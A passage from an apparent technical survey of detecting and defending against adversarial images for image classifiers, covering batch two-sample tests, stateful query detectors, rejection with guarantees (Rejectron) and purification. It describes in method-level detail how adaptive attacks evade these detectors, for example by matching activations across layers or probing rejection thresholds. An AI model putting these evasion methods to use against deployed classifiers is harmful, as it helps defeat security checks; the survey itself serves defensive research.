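Here $X_0$ is the set of original images, $\Delta$ contains a perturbation $\delta_j$ for each image, and $t_j$ is the wrong class the attacker wants for image $j$. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier predicts that class. $\text{MMD}_i$ is the distance at layer $i$ to a "guide set" $X_g$ of clean images that the classifier assigns to the same classes. The attack runs 200 steps of PGD on 250 images at a time. It also averages over three guide sets, because a batch fitted too closely to one set of clean images could still look unusual compared with another.

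The sum over layers was necessary. When Kaya and colleagues attacked only the layer that SAMMD uses, SAMMD flagged just 1% of batches of 100 images, but similar tests on most of the earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100%. Attacking every layer fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 97% of images, and SAMMD flagged 0%, 2% and 6% of batches of 100, 200 and 300. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of clean batches. A test based on the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did no better than SAMMD.

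Evading the test makes the attack less effective. When $\gamma$ rose from 1 to 128, the share of 300-image batches that SAMMD flagged fell from 20% to almost none, but the share of images that fooled the classifier also fell, from 100% to 58%. More data helped the defender. SAMMD flagged 78% of batches when it had 1,000 adversarial images to tune the kernel and another 1,000 to test. Few defenders will have 2,000 images from one attack, and by the time they do, the attack has had plenty of time to do harm.

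Batch tests caught one kind of attack that beats many single-input detectors. Tramèr and colleagues had evaded several such detectors by making each adversarial image match the scores of one clean image. When Kaya and colleagues similarly matched each adversarial image to the activations of one clean image, tests on most layers still flagged more than 60% of batches of 100. Each match is slightly off, and if the errors tend to go in the same direction, they add up over a batch. Imitating the whole distribution avoided this problem, and the resulting images, unchanged, also did well against single-input detectors. Against the kernel density detector, a version of the AUC restricted to low false-positive rates fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

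The attack requires good access to the network. When Kaya and colleagues built the images on one network and sent them to another of the same design, only 46% fooled the second network, and a test on the most revealing layer flagged 84% of batches of 100. Against an adversarially trained network, 42% of the attack's images fooled the classifier, and SAMMD flagged 37% of batches of 300. Ordinary PGD images fooled it at the same rate, but SAMMD flagged every batch of them.

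### Testing a batch and then denoising it

*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a practical problem with batch tests: throwing away every flagged batch also throws away any clean inputs in it. A batch that passes an MMD test goes straight to the classifier, and a flagged batch first goes through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbations. Mistakes by the test then do less harm, and most clean inputs avoid the loss of accuracy that denoising can cause.

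Zhang and colleagues first tune the kernel for test power on clean and adversarial images, much as Gao and colleagues did. They then train the denoiser on adversarial images with extra random noise, aiming for output that has a small MMD from clean images and that the classifier labels correctly. They report better accuracy than earlier defences on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including under attacks designed with knowledge of the system. But if an attacker's images pass the batch test, they skip the denoiser and go directly to an unprotected classifier.

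Zhang and colleagues argue that passing the test defeats the attacker's own purpose. They prove, for two classes, that a classifier's error rate on the adversarial distribution $D_A$ is limited by its error rate on the clean distribution $D_C$ and the distance between the two:

$$R(D_A) \le R(D_C) + d_1(D_C, D_A), \qquad d_1(D_C,D_A) = 2\sup_B \big|\Pr_{D_C}[B]-\Pr_{D_A}[B]\big|$$

The supremum is over every set $B$ of possible inputs. An attacker who makes the adversarial distribution more like the clean one therefore lowers the limit on how many errors the attack can cause. They offer this to explain why batch tests withstand adaptive attacks.

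The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on MMD tests. One of the sets $B$ contains exactly the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier errs on 5% of clean inputs and on every adversarial one, this set alone makes $d_1$ at least 1.9. But to measure that difference, the defender would have to know which inputs the classifier gets wrong, and would then not need a detector. MMD on a finite batch is a much weaker measure and can miss the difference completely. For example, Kaya and colleagues' attack fooled the classifier on 97% of images, while the MMD tests did little better than chance.

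### Spread and sensitivity to noise

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test that works on smaller batches. Against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, SAMMD flagged 83% of batches of 50 but only 29% of batches of 10. They argue that MMD mostly responds to shifts in the average of the activations, while attacks also change how widely activations spread and how much they vary under noise. Their test USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), released in June 2026, measures these two properties instead.

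The first statistic, variance discrepancy (VD), compares spread. Let $f(z)$ be the activations of the second-to-last layer for input $z$ and $\ell$ a Gaussian kernel. The spread of a set $Z$ is one minus the average similarity between its members:

$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\ell\big(f(z_i),f(z_j)\big), \qquad \text{VD} = \big(V(X)-V(Y)\big)^2$$

Because of the square, a batch can look suspicious by being more tightly clustered than clean data as well as by being more scattered.

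The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures sensitivity to noise. The defender makes 200 noisy copies of each input, $x+\delta_1, \dots, x+\delta_K$, with noise of about one brightness level, and computes the covariance of their activations:

$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)^\top$$

Here $\bar f_x$ is the average over the noisy copies. Activations should vary more under noise for inputs close to a decision boundary. PCD is the MMD between the covariance matrices of the reference set and those of the queries.

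USAD combines the two statistics much as Mahalanobis distance combines activations. It gives less weight to a statistic that varies a lot between clean batches, and avoids double counting where the two overlap. A permutation test with 100 shuffles sets the threshold, so the defender flags a batch at the 5% level if at most four shuffles produce a value at least as high as the original.

Zhou and colleagues tested all-adversarial batches made with plain PGD and with an adaptive version that also tries to lower the statistic in use. The table shows test power on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255:

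| Test | Attack | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | PGD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 |
| VD | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | Adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| PCD | PGD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| PCD | Adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| USAD | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | Adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

This is a large improvement over SAMMD against plain PGD, but smaller perturbations remain hard to detect. At a budget of 1/255, USAD flagged only 30% of batches of 50 images made with AutoAttack.

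VD did best against plain PGD and worst against the adaptive attack. One can see why it is easy to evade. MMD is the distance between two average vectors, $\mu_P$ for clean data and $\mu_Q$ for the queries, in a space that the kernel defines. With a Gaussian kernel, spread is simply $1-\|\mu\|^2$, so VD compares only the lengths of the two vectors. Since neither is longer than 1,

$$\big(\|\mu_P\|^2-\|\mu_Q\|^2\big)^2 \le 4\,\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2 = 4\,\text{MMD}^2$$

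An attack that brings the MMD at this layer close to zero must therefore also bring VD close to zero. VD can't detect any difference that MMD would miss on unlimited data, so its advantage seems to be lower noise on small batches.

An attacker using Kaya and colleagues' method would still have to deal with PCD, which the inequality doesn't cover. The natural approach is to add PCD to the objective and average the gradient over several draws of the noise. This would be slow, but the statistic doesn't prevent it.

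### How strong was the adaptive attack?

Zhou and colleagues designed the adaptive attack on USAD themselves, and it looks weak. They report that all their iterative attacks take five steps, each a fifth of the budget, so a pixel that moves the wrong way in the first step can hardly recover in the remaining four. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the USAD statistic, with no constant to balance the two, although they can differ greatly in size. Kaya and colleagues took 200 steps and searched for the best balance.

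The table's results are also a little strange. With ten queries, the adaptive attacks reduced VD's power to 0.19 and PCD's to 0.39, but the attack on the combination left its power at 0.82. Lowering both statistics at once may be hard, or five steps may be too few for the harder problem, as happened when Yu and colleagues combined four loss terms in one attack.

No outside group seems to have attacked USAD yet. The closest precedent is SAMMD, whose designers, Gao and colleagues, also reported that it withstood their adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues say they followed Gao and colleagues' strategy when designing their attack on USAD, and Feng Liu co-authored both the SAMMD and USAD papers. Kaya and colleagues had already shown that SAMMD's robustness disappeared under a better attack. Until someone runs a comparable attack on USAD, 0.818 is best read as an upper limit on its power against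 informed attackers at a batch size of ten.

### Dilution, harmless changes and mixed batches

All of those batches were entirely adversarial, which makes detection easier. An attacker can mix ordinary images with the adversarial ones, and on a shared service other people's queries will also dilute the batch. In the example at the start of this section, a batch of 50 with only ten adversarial inputs has an average score of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the defender's chance of flagging it falls from 97% to about 17%. To get back to 97%, the defender would need a batch of 1,250 with 250 adversarial inputs. If the adversarial share falls by a factor of five, the batch has to be 25 times larger to keep the same chance of detection.

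Zhou and colleagues give roughly the same rule for VD and PCD. In their tests, USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images made with plain PGD, but only 35% of the batches when 40 clean images were added to the ten. VD alone flagged 78% of these diluted batches, so under dilution USAD, the combined test, does worse than one of its parts, although it is much harder to evade. SAMMD flagged 5%, barely more than the 4% it flagged when every image was clean. An attacker who needs to get only one adversarial image through can hide it among 49 clean ones, and a batch test of this size has very little chance of detecting it.

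A two-sample test also detects any difference between the queries and the reference set, whether or not it comes from an attack. In Grosse and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits, slightly blurring the images raised the MMD to 1.02, compared with 0.60 for the fast gradient sign method at a large budget. Images from a new camera could therefore produce a larger MMD than an attack does. A user who sends only pictures of dogs could have the same effect if the reference set contains every class equally. Kaya and colleagues avoided this class mismatch by choosing clean images to match the classes that the classifier predicted for the batch.

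Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger USAD and that the reference set has to represent the data the system receives. They tested one harmless change and found that VD and PCD still separated batches with that change well from adversarial ones. To use that difference, the defender would need a second threshold between harmless and adversarial changes, which the permutation test doesn't provide because it only compares the queries with the reference set.

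The guarantee on false alarms also fails if the inputs aren't independent. Photographs that one person takes on the same afternoon resemble each other more than random images from the reference set do, so a clean album may look like it comes from a different distribution. Even when the guarantee holds, 5% is a high rate for a busy system. A service that tests a million clean images a day in batches of 50 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, affecting 50,000 images. A stricter level such as 0.1% would reduce the test's power. It would also require at least 999 shuffles, since the 100 that Zhou and colleagues use can't produce a $p$ below about 0.0099.

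When a test flags a batch, the defender still doesn't know which input is adversarial, as Grosse and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Splitting the batch and testing the halves is possible, but the test loses power as the batches get smaller. USAD's statistics can be written as a sum with one term per query, so the defender can rank the inputs by their contribution to the alarm and check the highest first. The guarantee still covers only the batch as a whole. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose USAD as a monitor that slows down a suspicious source, turns on defences that need more computation, or alerts a person. It takes about 0.13 seconds per batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images and 0.77 seconds for ImageNet, which is fast enough for this use. Other methods use a batch of unlabelled test inputs to learn which of them to reject.

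### Catching the attack while it is being built

Batch tests are poorly suited to catching a single adversarial image, but an attacker without access to the model's internals usually has to send many queries to make one. To estimate the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by changing one pixel value at a time, an attacker would need 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each changed value. Practical attacks use random directions instead, which requires fewer queries per step, but they take many steps. Most of these queries are almost identical, which is unusual for ordinary users.

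Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector on this observation in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It is "stateful" because it remembers earlier queries. A neural network $e$, trained to give similar outputs for slightly altered copies of the same picture, converts each query into a short vector. The detector then measures the average distance to the $k$ nearest earlier queries $q_{(1)}, \dots, q_{(k)}$ from the same account:

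$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|e(x)-e(q_{(i)})\big\|$$

A small distance between a user's queries is suspicious. The defender sets the threshold by measuring how far apart unrelated clean images normally are. This uses the clean distribution differently from a density estimate. Each query may look ordinary by itself, but one person is unlikely to send fifty nearly identical images. When the detector raises an alarm, the operator can close the account, so the attacker has to keep opening new ones.

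In the same paper, Chen and colleagues proposed query blinding, an attack on such detectors. The attacker transforms each query before sending it, for instance by rotating it or changing its brightness, and uses the model's answer to infer how it would have labelled the original. The attack works if the transformation hides the similarity between queries without making the answers useless.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compares each query with earlier ones from all users, so it doesn't rely on accounts. To make this fast, it rounds the pixel values, computes hashes (short codes) for many overlapping segments of the image, and stores a selection of them as a fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many segments and therefore many hashes, while unrelated images share hardly any. Li and colleagues tested eight attacks and reported that Blacklight detected all of them, often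 after only a few queries. The system rejects the queries it detects, even when they come from a new account, so the attacker gets no useful answers from them.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) that this protection was much weaker than it looked. Existing attacks send queries very close together because that gives accurate estimates, but many can work with queries that are further apart. The attacker first sends pairs of queries to find how different they must be to avoid rejection. The attack then uses steps of about that size and replaces any query that is still rejected with a new random one. With this change, attacks that had almost never succeeded against recent stateful defences succeeded almost every time, using a practical number of queries.

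The attack gets its information from the rejections, so an operator could try to hide them, for instance by returning a plausible but false label. This makes the threshold harder to find, but it gives wrong answers to honest users whose queries trigger the detector. A looser threshold would force the attacker to send more widely spaced queries, but it would also flag more people who upload several photographs of the same scene. Some of the same researchers later analysed this trade-off mathematically. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that defences that control the system's responses are a useful addition to a robust model, but that adaptive attackers can get around them, so the defender has to adapt as well.

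Stateful detection may still slow an attack and, where each query costs money, make it more expensive. It doesn't help if the attacker builds the adversarial image on a substitute model and submits it once, because there is no series of queries to detect.

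## Rejection with a guarantee, 2020 to 2026

A batch test can detect that something is wrong with a batch, but not which inputs to reject. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use the batch to identify them. They also prove limits on how many errors get through and how many clean inputs the system rejects. Their proof assumes no perturbation budget, so the attacker may replace test inputs with anything. The attacker may also know the training data, the classifier and the algorithm.

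### Errors on Q and rejections on P

The learner receives $n$ training inputs from the clean distribution $P$, with correct labels, and $n$ test inputs from another distribution $Q$, without labels. $Q$ can be anything, from photographs taken with a new camera to whatever an attacker sends. The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify, and rejects everything outside $S$. If $f$ gives the true labels, the two quantities of interest are

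$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x) \text{ and } x\in S], \qquad \text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]$$

An algorithm "PQ-learns" a class of functions if, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every $f$ in the class, $\text{err}_Q+\text{rej}_P\le\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.) The running time and the number of examples may grow only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

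Rejections are counted on $P$, although the system will run on $Q$, because a low rejection rate on $Q$ can't always be guaranteed without risking errors. Suppose $P$ contains only photographs taken by day and $Q$ only photographs taken at night. Two functions in the class can agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night-time one, so a learner can't tell from the training labels which is right. If it has to answer, it could be wrong every time, and the only safe choice may be to reject all of $Q$. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the distributions overlap, the rejection rate on $Q$ is at most $\text{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between them. If an attacker replaces 10% of an otherwise clean stream, that distance is at most 0.1.

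The learner also needs to see the test inputs. It can't reject every unfamiliar input in advance, because new clean inputs are unfamiliar too. If it fixes $S$ beforehand, the attacker can look for a single accepted input that $h$ gets wrong and send only that. The error rate on this $Q$ is 100%, and $Q$ has no overlap with $P$ if clean inputs never repeat exactly. A learner that sees the whole test batch can notice a thousand copies of the same input, even though one copy may look normal.

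### Looking for a rival

Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. It goes like this:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no mistakes on the training data, and start by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a rival $c$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input, seen or unseen, on which the two disagree. Then go back to step 2.
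4. Otherwise, stop.

The search in step 2 maximises

$$s(c) = \frac{\#\{\text{accepted test inputs with } c\ne h\}}{n} - (n+1)\,\frac{\#\{\text{training inputs with } c\ne h\}}{n}$$

Disagreeing on one training input lowers a rival's score by more than disagreeing on every test input could raise it, so the best rival never disagrees on a training input. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

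Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and each function in the class labels a number 1 if it is at or above the function's threshold and 0 otherwise. The 1,000 training numbers all lie below 3 (label 0) or above 7 (label 1), and $h$ has its threshold at 5. The test set has 900 similar numbers and 100 copies of 4.5. A function with its threshold at 4 agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees on the 100 copies, which are 10% of the test set. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, Rejectron rejects everything from 4 up to 5, finds no other function that disagrees with $h$ often enough, and stops without determining whether $h$ was right about 4.5. If the attacker had sent only 40 copies among 1,000 inputs, the disagreement would have been 4%, and Rejectron would have accepted all 40.

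Errors are rare because the true function $f$ fits the training data, which makes it a possible rival to $h$. If the system accepted inputs that $h$ mislabelled, and these made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all of them and Rejectron couldn't have stopped. This holds for any test set, so knowing the algorithm doesn't help the attacker. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it should rarely reject new clean inputs, which come from the same distribution. This extension to new inputs works only if the function class is simple enough for the amount of data.

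### Putting numbers into the bound

The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds. For test inputs drawn from a fixed $Q$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\text{err}_Q\le 2\epsilon^*$ and $\text{rej}_P\le\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

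They prove a separate bound for an attacker who alters a clean test set after seeing $h$. The share of errors on the altered set and the share of the original clean inputs that the system would reject are then each at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2 2n}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound is tighter because it covers only the test inputs the learner has seen, not future ones. With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limits are:

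| Training inputs, and as many test inputs | Errors, fixed $Q$ | Clean rejections, fixed $Q$ | Errors and clean rejections (each), informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 29% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Apart from a logarithmic factor, halving the limits takes four times as much data, though twice as much is enough when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the slower rate for every class, and that the learner needs large numbers of both training and test inputs.

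Even the bottom row gives little protection against rare attacks. A 2% error rate on a million inputs allows 20,000 errors, so if only 100 inputs are adversarial, all 100 can get through without violating the guarantee. The theorem limits attackers who need many inputs to get through, such as spammers, but not someone who needs to fool the system only once.

The bound soon becomes useless for images. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values has a VC dimension of 3,073. With the dataset's 50,000 training images, the bound against an informed attacker is above 100%, and lowering it to 10% would take about 15 million labelled images and as many test images. Neural networks generally have a much larger VC dimension.

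### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the true labelling function doesn't change and that it belongs to the class the learner searches. The first assumption is reasonable for adversarial photographs, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The second is harder to accept, because it requires the class to contain a function that labels both clean and adversarial inputs correctly, and nobody has yet found a network that labels every slightly altered photograph correctly. Without such a function, the argument that $f$ is a possible rival fails.

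A little noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best function in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both training and test data, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. When $\eta$ is 1%, this bound is about 3.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially difficult on tasks where machine learning can't already achieve low error.

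Finding a rival is also difficult. The learner can treat this as ordinary training on an artificial dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training input, labelled by $h$, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite label. But the proof requires the best possible fit to these partly contradictory labels, which can be very hard to find even for linear classifiers. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding it.

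Goldwasser and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties in their own experiments by using a simpler method. URejectron, an unsupervised version of Rejectron, searches for two functions that agree on the training inputs and disagree on the test inputs, so it needs no labels and works with any classifier. They ran only its most basic form, which trains one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever clearly looks like a test input.

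Goldwasser and colleagues used eight lowercase letters from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 7,000 training images of each. For the attack, they made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. They mixed these with an equal number of clean letters. A second test set mixed lowercase letters with capitals. On both sets, some threshold gave few errors and few rejections of clean letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but is trained without access to the test inputs, had an error rate of only 0.81% on the capitals. They report its error rate on the attack as 77%, which is too high for a set that is half clean letters, so the figure may cover the copies alone.

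This shows why seeing the batch helps, but the attack was easy to catch because the attacker knew only the classifier's answers and did not try to hide the repetition.

### Cheaper ways to decide what to reject

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced the search for a rival with an easier problem. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier and divides all inputs into two slices, those the classifier labels 0 and those it labels 1. Within each slice, the algorithm trains a model to distinguish test inputs from training inputs while almost never mistaking a training input for a test input. It rejects whatever this model identifies as a test input, then trains another model on the rest.

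An example with four points shows why the slicing matters. Let the class be the lines through the origin, with label 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the test set adds $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The learner should reject the two new points, because the training labels do not determine their labels. But every line in the class puts opposite points on opposite sides, so none can separate both new points from both old ones. Each slice contains one old point and one new one, which a line in the class can separate.

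Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as "reliable learning". A reliable learner must find a classifier that almost never makes one kind of mistake, such as a false positive, however noisy the labels are. Under standard assumptions, PQ learning is easier than learning with arbitrary noise but harder than ordinary noise-free learning. Conjunctions, rules that require several features to be present at once, are easy to learn without noise, but a PQ learner even for these would solve a long-standing open problem.

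Another approach is to judge the test distribution as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give efficient algorithms that certify how well a classifier will do on a test distribution without seeing its labels. The algorithms may reject the whole distribution if they detect a shift, but they must accept one that matches the training data. They compare averages, such as the average product of two input values, between the training and test sets. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that such a test can reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift. An attacker could therefore shut the system down with a few strange inputs.

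Goel and colleagues made the test tolerant by checking only whether these averages are much too large. If the average of some squared polynomial $p(x)^2$ is far higher on the test inputs than on clean data, the inputs with the highest values are mostly outliers. The algorithm removes the region where $p(x)^2$ is largest and checks again. This procedure gave the first PQ learners that remain efficient as the number of input dimensions grows, including learners for linear classifiers and decision trees.

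But "efficient" has a technical meaning here. With noisy labels, learning a linear classifier on $d$-dimensional data to a target error of $\epsilon$ takes time of about $d^{1/\epsilon^4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a target error of 10% gives an exponent of around 10,000. Without noise, the exponent grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The results also assume that clean data comes from particular distributions, such as a Gaussian, which photographs don't follow.

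Two papers from May 2026 continue this work. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* builds a PQ learner out of learners that can only accept or refuse a whole distribution. It divides the inputs into regions and runs one of these learners on each. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* fits a classifier to the training data with polynomial regression, then uses the classifier and unlabelled examples from both distributions to choose which inputs to reject.

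### One input at a time

Rejectron needs the whole test set before it can reject anything. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic for many uses, so *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* studies a stream of inputs instead. In each round, the attacker either lets a clean input through or substitutes one of their own. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the true label. Its total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstentions on the attacker's inputs do not count as errors, but the learner never finds out which inputs came from the attacker.

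Learning a threshold between 0 and 1 is a simple example of how abstention helps. A learner that must always predict can be wrong in every round, because the attacker can keep choosing numbers in the gap where the label is still undetermined. Now suppose the learner knows the clean distribution and may abstain. When an input lands in the gap, the learner predicts the label that would leave the more probable part of the gap undetermined, so each mistake cuts the gap's probability by at least half. After at most 20 mistakes, that probability is below one in a million. The learner then abstains on any input in the gap, and over a million rounds, fewer than one clean input will land there on average.

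Goel and colleagues extend this idea to any class with VC dimension $d$, with a total error of about $d^2\log T$ over $T$ rounds, however many inputs the attacker inserts. This bound requires knowing the clean distribution. Without it, they could handle only simple classes, such as those with VC dimension 1, where the error grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) addresses the case where the distribution is unknown, using probabilities estimated from a sample. Goel and colleagues also assume that the classifier receives the true label after each round, which rarely happens in deployment.

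*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. The learner gets complete demonstrations from a training environment, but from a new environment it gets only the situations the expert encountered, not the expert's actions. For example, a car might learn from fully recorded drives in one city and dashcam footage from another. The learner should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

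Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares the learned policy with a few "validators", other policies that also fit the demonstrations, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. A small number of validators is enough. If one draws 21 policies at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the chance that a particular one disagrees with the learned policy before any of the others does is at most 1 in 21. The other 20 therefore stop the car in time in at least 20 of 21 cases on average. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to turn this into a guarantee against any policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. If Rejectron ran separately at every step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. For policies without randomness, SeqRejectron avoids that growth as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded.

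### On deep networks

No well-known study seems to have tried Slice-and-Dice, sequential abstention, tolerant learning or SeqRejectron on deep networks under attack. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) adapted Rejectron to deep networks but tested it only on natural changes in the data. They objected that Rejectron handles only two classes and needs an artificial dataset of 2.5 billion images for a training set of 50,000. Their main objection was that nothing prevents the rival from overfitting. A flexible network can learn to disagree with $h$ on almost any test input, clean or not.

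The Detectron therefore measures how much easier it is to disagree on the new batch than on clean data. It gives each test input a small weight instead of copying the training data. It trains up to five rivals in turn on the batch, does the same on clean batches of equal size, and flags the new batch if the rivals disagree with the original network unusually often. A second version uses the uncertainty of the combined predictions instead of disagreement. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs subtly from CIFAR-10, the two versions flagged 83% and 92% of batches at a 5% false-positive rate. The best earlier method flagged 74%, and an MMD test with a trained kernel flagged 5%, no better than chance. With ten images, the Detectron flagged only 35% to 37%.

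URejectron is the only method from the original paper that researchers have attacked on a deep network. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tested it with a ResNet-18 on photographs of German traffic signs, with half of the test images adversarial. URejectron worked against images made with PGD, but Carlini and Wagner's attack produced images so close to the clean ones that URejectron accepted them, which caused many errors.

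Later that year, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, designed an attack for defences that learn from the test batch. These defences are hard to attack because changing the batch also changes the defence. The attack runs the defence on altered batches, collects the resulting models, and looks for one batch that fools them all. They report that even weak versions of the attack broke URejectron. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its limits are far above 100% for a network of that size and it assumes an exact search that nobody can carry out on such a network.

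Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, also combined rejection with access to the test inputs, but went back to a perturbation budget. In their theoretical construction, the defender looks for a classifier whose labels stay the same within a third of the budget around both the training and the test inputs. The defender then rejects any input within that distance of a decision boundary, much as in Tramèr's conversion of classifiers into detectors. They prove that rejection can triple the perturbation size that a defender with access to the test inputs can withstand, although the search may find no suitable classifier.

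A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, under attacks including one designed for it. Palumbo and colleagues compare this with 66.6% for the best earlier result, but that figure came from classifiers that have to label every image. Their measure counts a rejection as an error only if the attacker left the image unaltered, so a rejection is never counted as an error when an attack alters every image. The best classifier in Bunzel's 2026 review withstands attacks on 75.28% of images at the same budget without rejecting any.

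## Correcting inputs or adapting the model instead of rejecting

Rejecting an input can do harm even when someone has tampered with it. A driverless car can't refuse to interpret a road sign, and a customer whose photograph was altered on the way to the bank still needs an answer. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can alter other people's inputs just enough for the system to reject them. Robust risk with detection doesn't measure this harm, because rejecting an altered input counts as a success.

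Instead of rejecting an adversarial input, a system can try to recover the correct label. Most attempts use purification, which alters the input to bring it closer to the clean distribution before classifying it. Others adapt the classifier to each input. Both methods always return a label, so one can compare them directly with an adversarially trained network at the same perturbation budget. By Tramèr's theorem, if we ignore computing time, withstanding a given budget without rejection is as hard as withstanding twice that budget with rejection.

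### Defense-GAN and gradient masking

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images. For each input $x$, the defence looks for the vector $z$ from which the generator $G$ produces the closest image:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

It approximates this with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, then classifies $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If the generator can produce only normal images, it shouldn't be able to reproduce the perturbation.

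On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method when the attacker knew the whole system. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the attacker having to backpropagate through all 200 steps of the search.

Their other results suggest that the search hid the gradient without making the system robust. When the attacker had no access to the system and ran the same attack on a substitute classifier, accuracy fell further, to between 91% and 93%. An attacker with full knowledge could also submit the images made with the substitute, so true accuracy against that attacker can't exceed 93%. The attack without access was the stronger one for all four classifiers they tested, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

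Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common gradient masking was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, though one of the seven, Defense-GAN, only partly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the three kinds of masking they identified. Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. Others are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. In the third kind, a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode.

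Their answer to the first problem was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier $g$ to get the purified image, but pretends that $g$ left the image unchanged when computing the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

An attacker can often get past a purifier by treating it as the identity function when computing gradients, because a good purifier returns something close to its input. This also avoids backpropagating through long chains of computation, such as PixelDefend's pixel-by-pixel correction. Against defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

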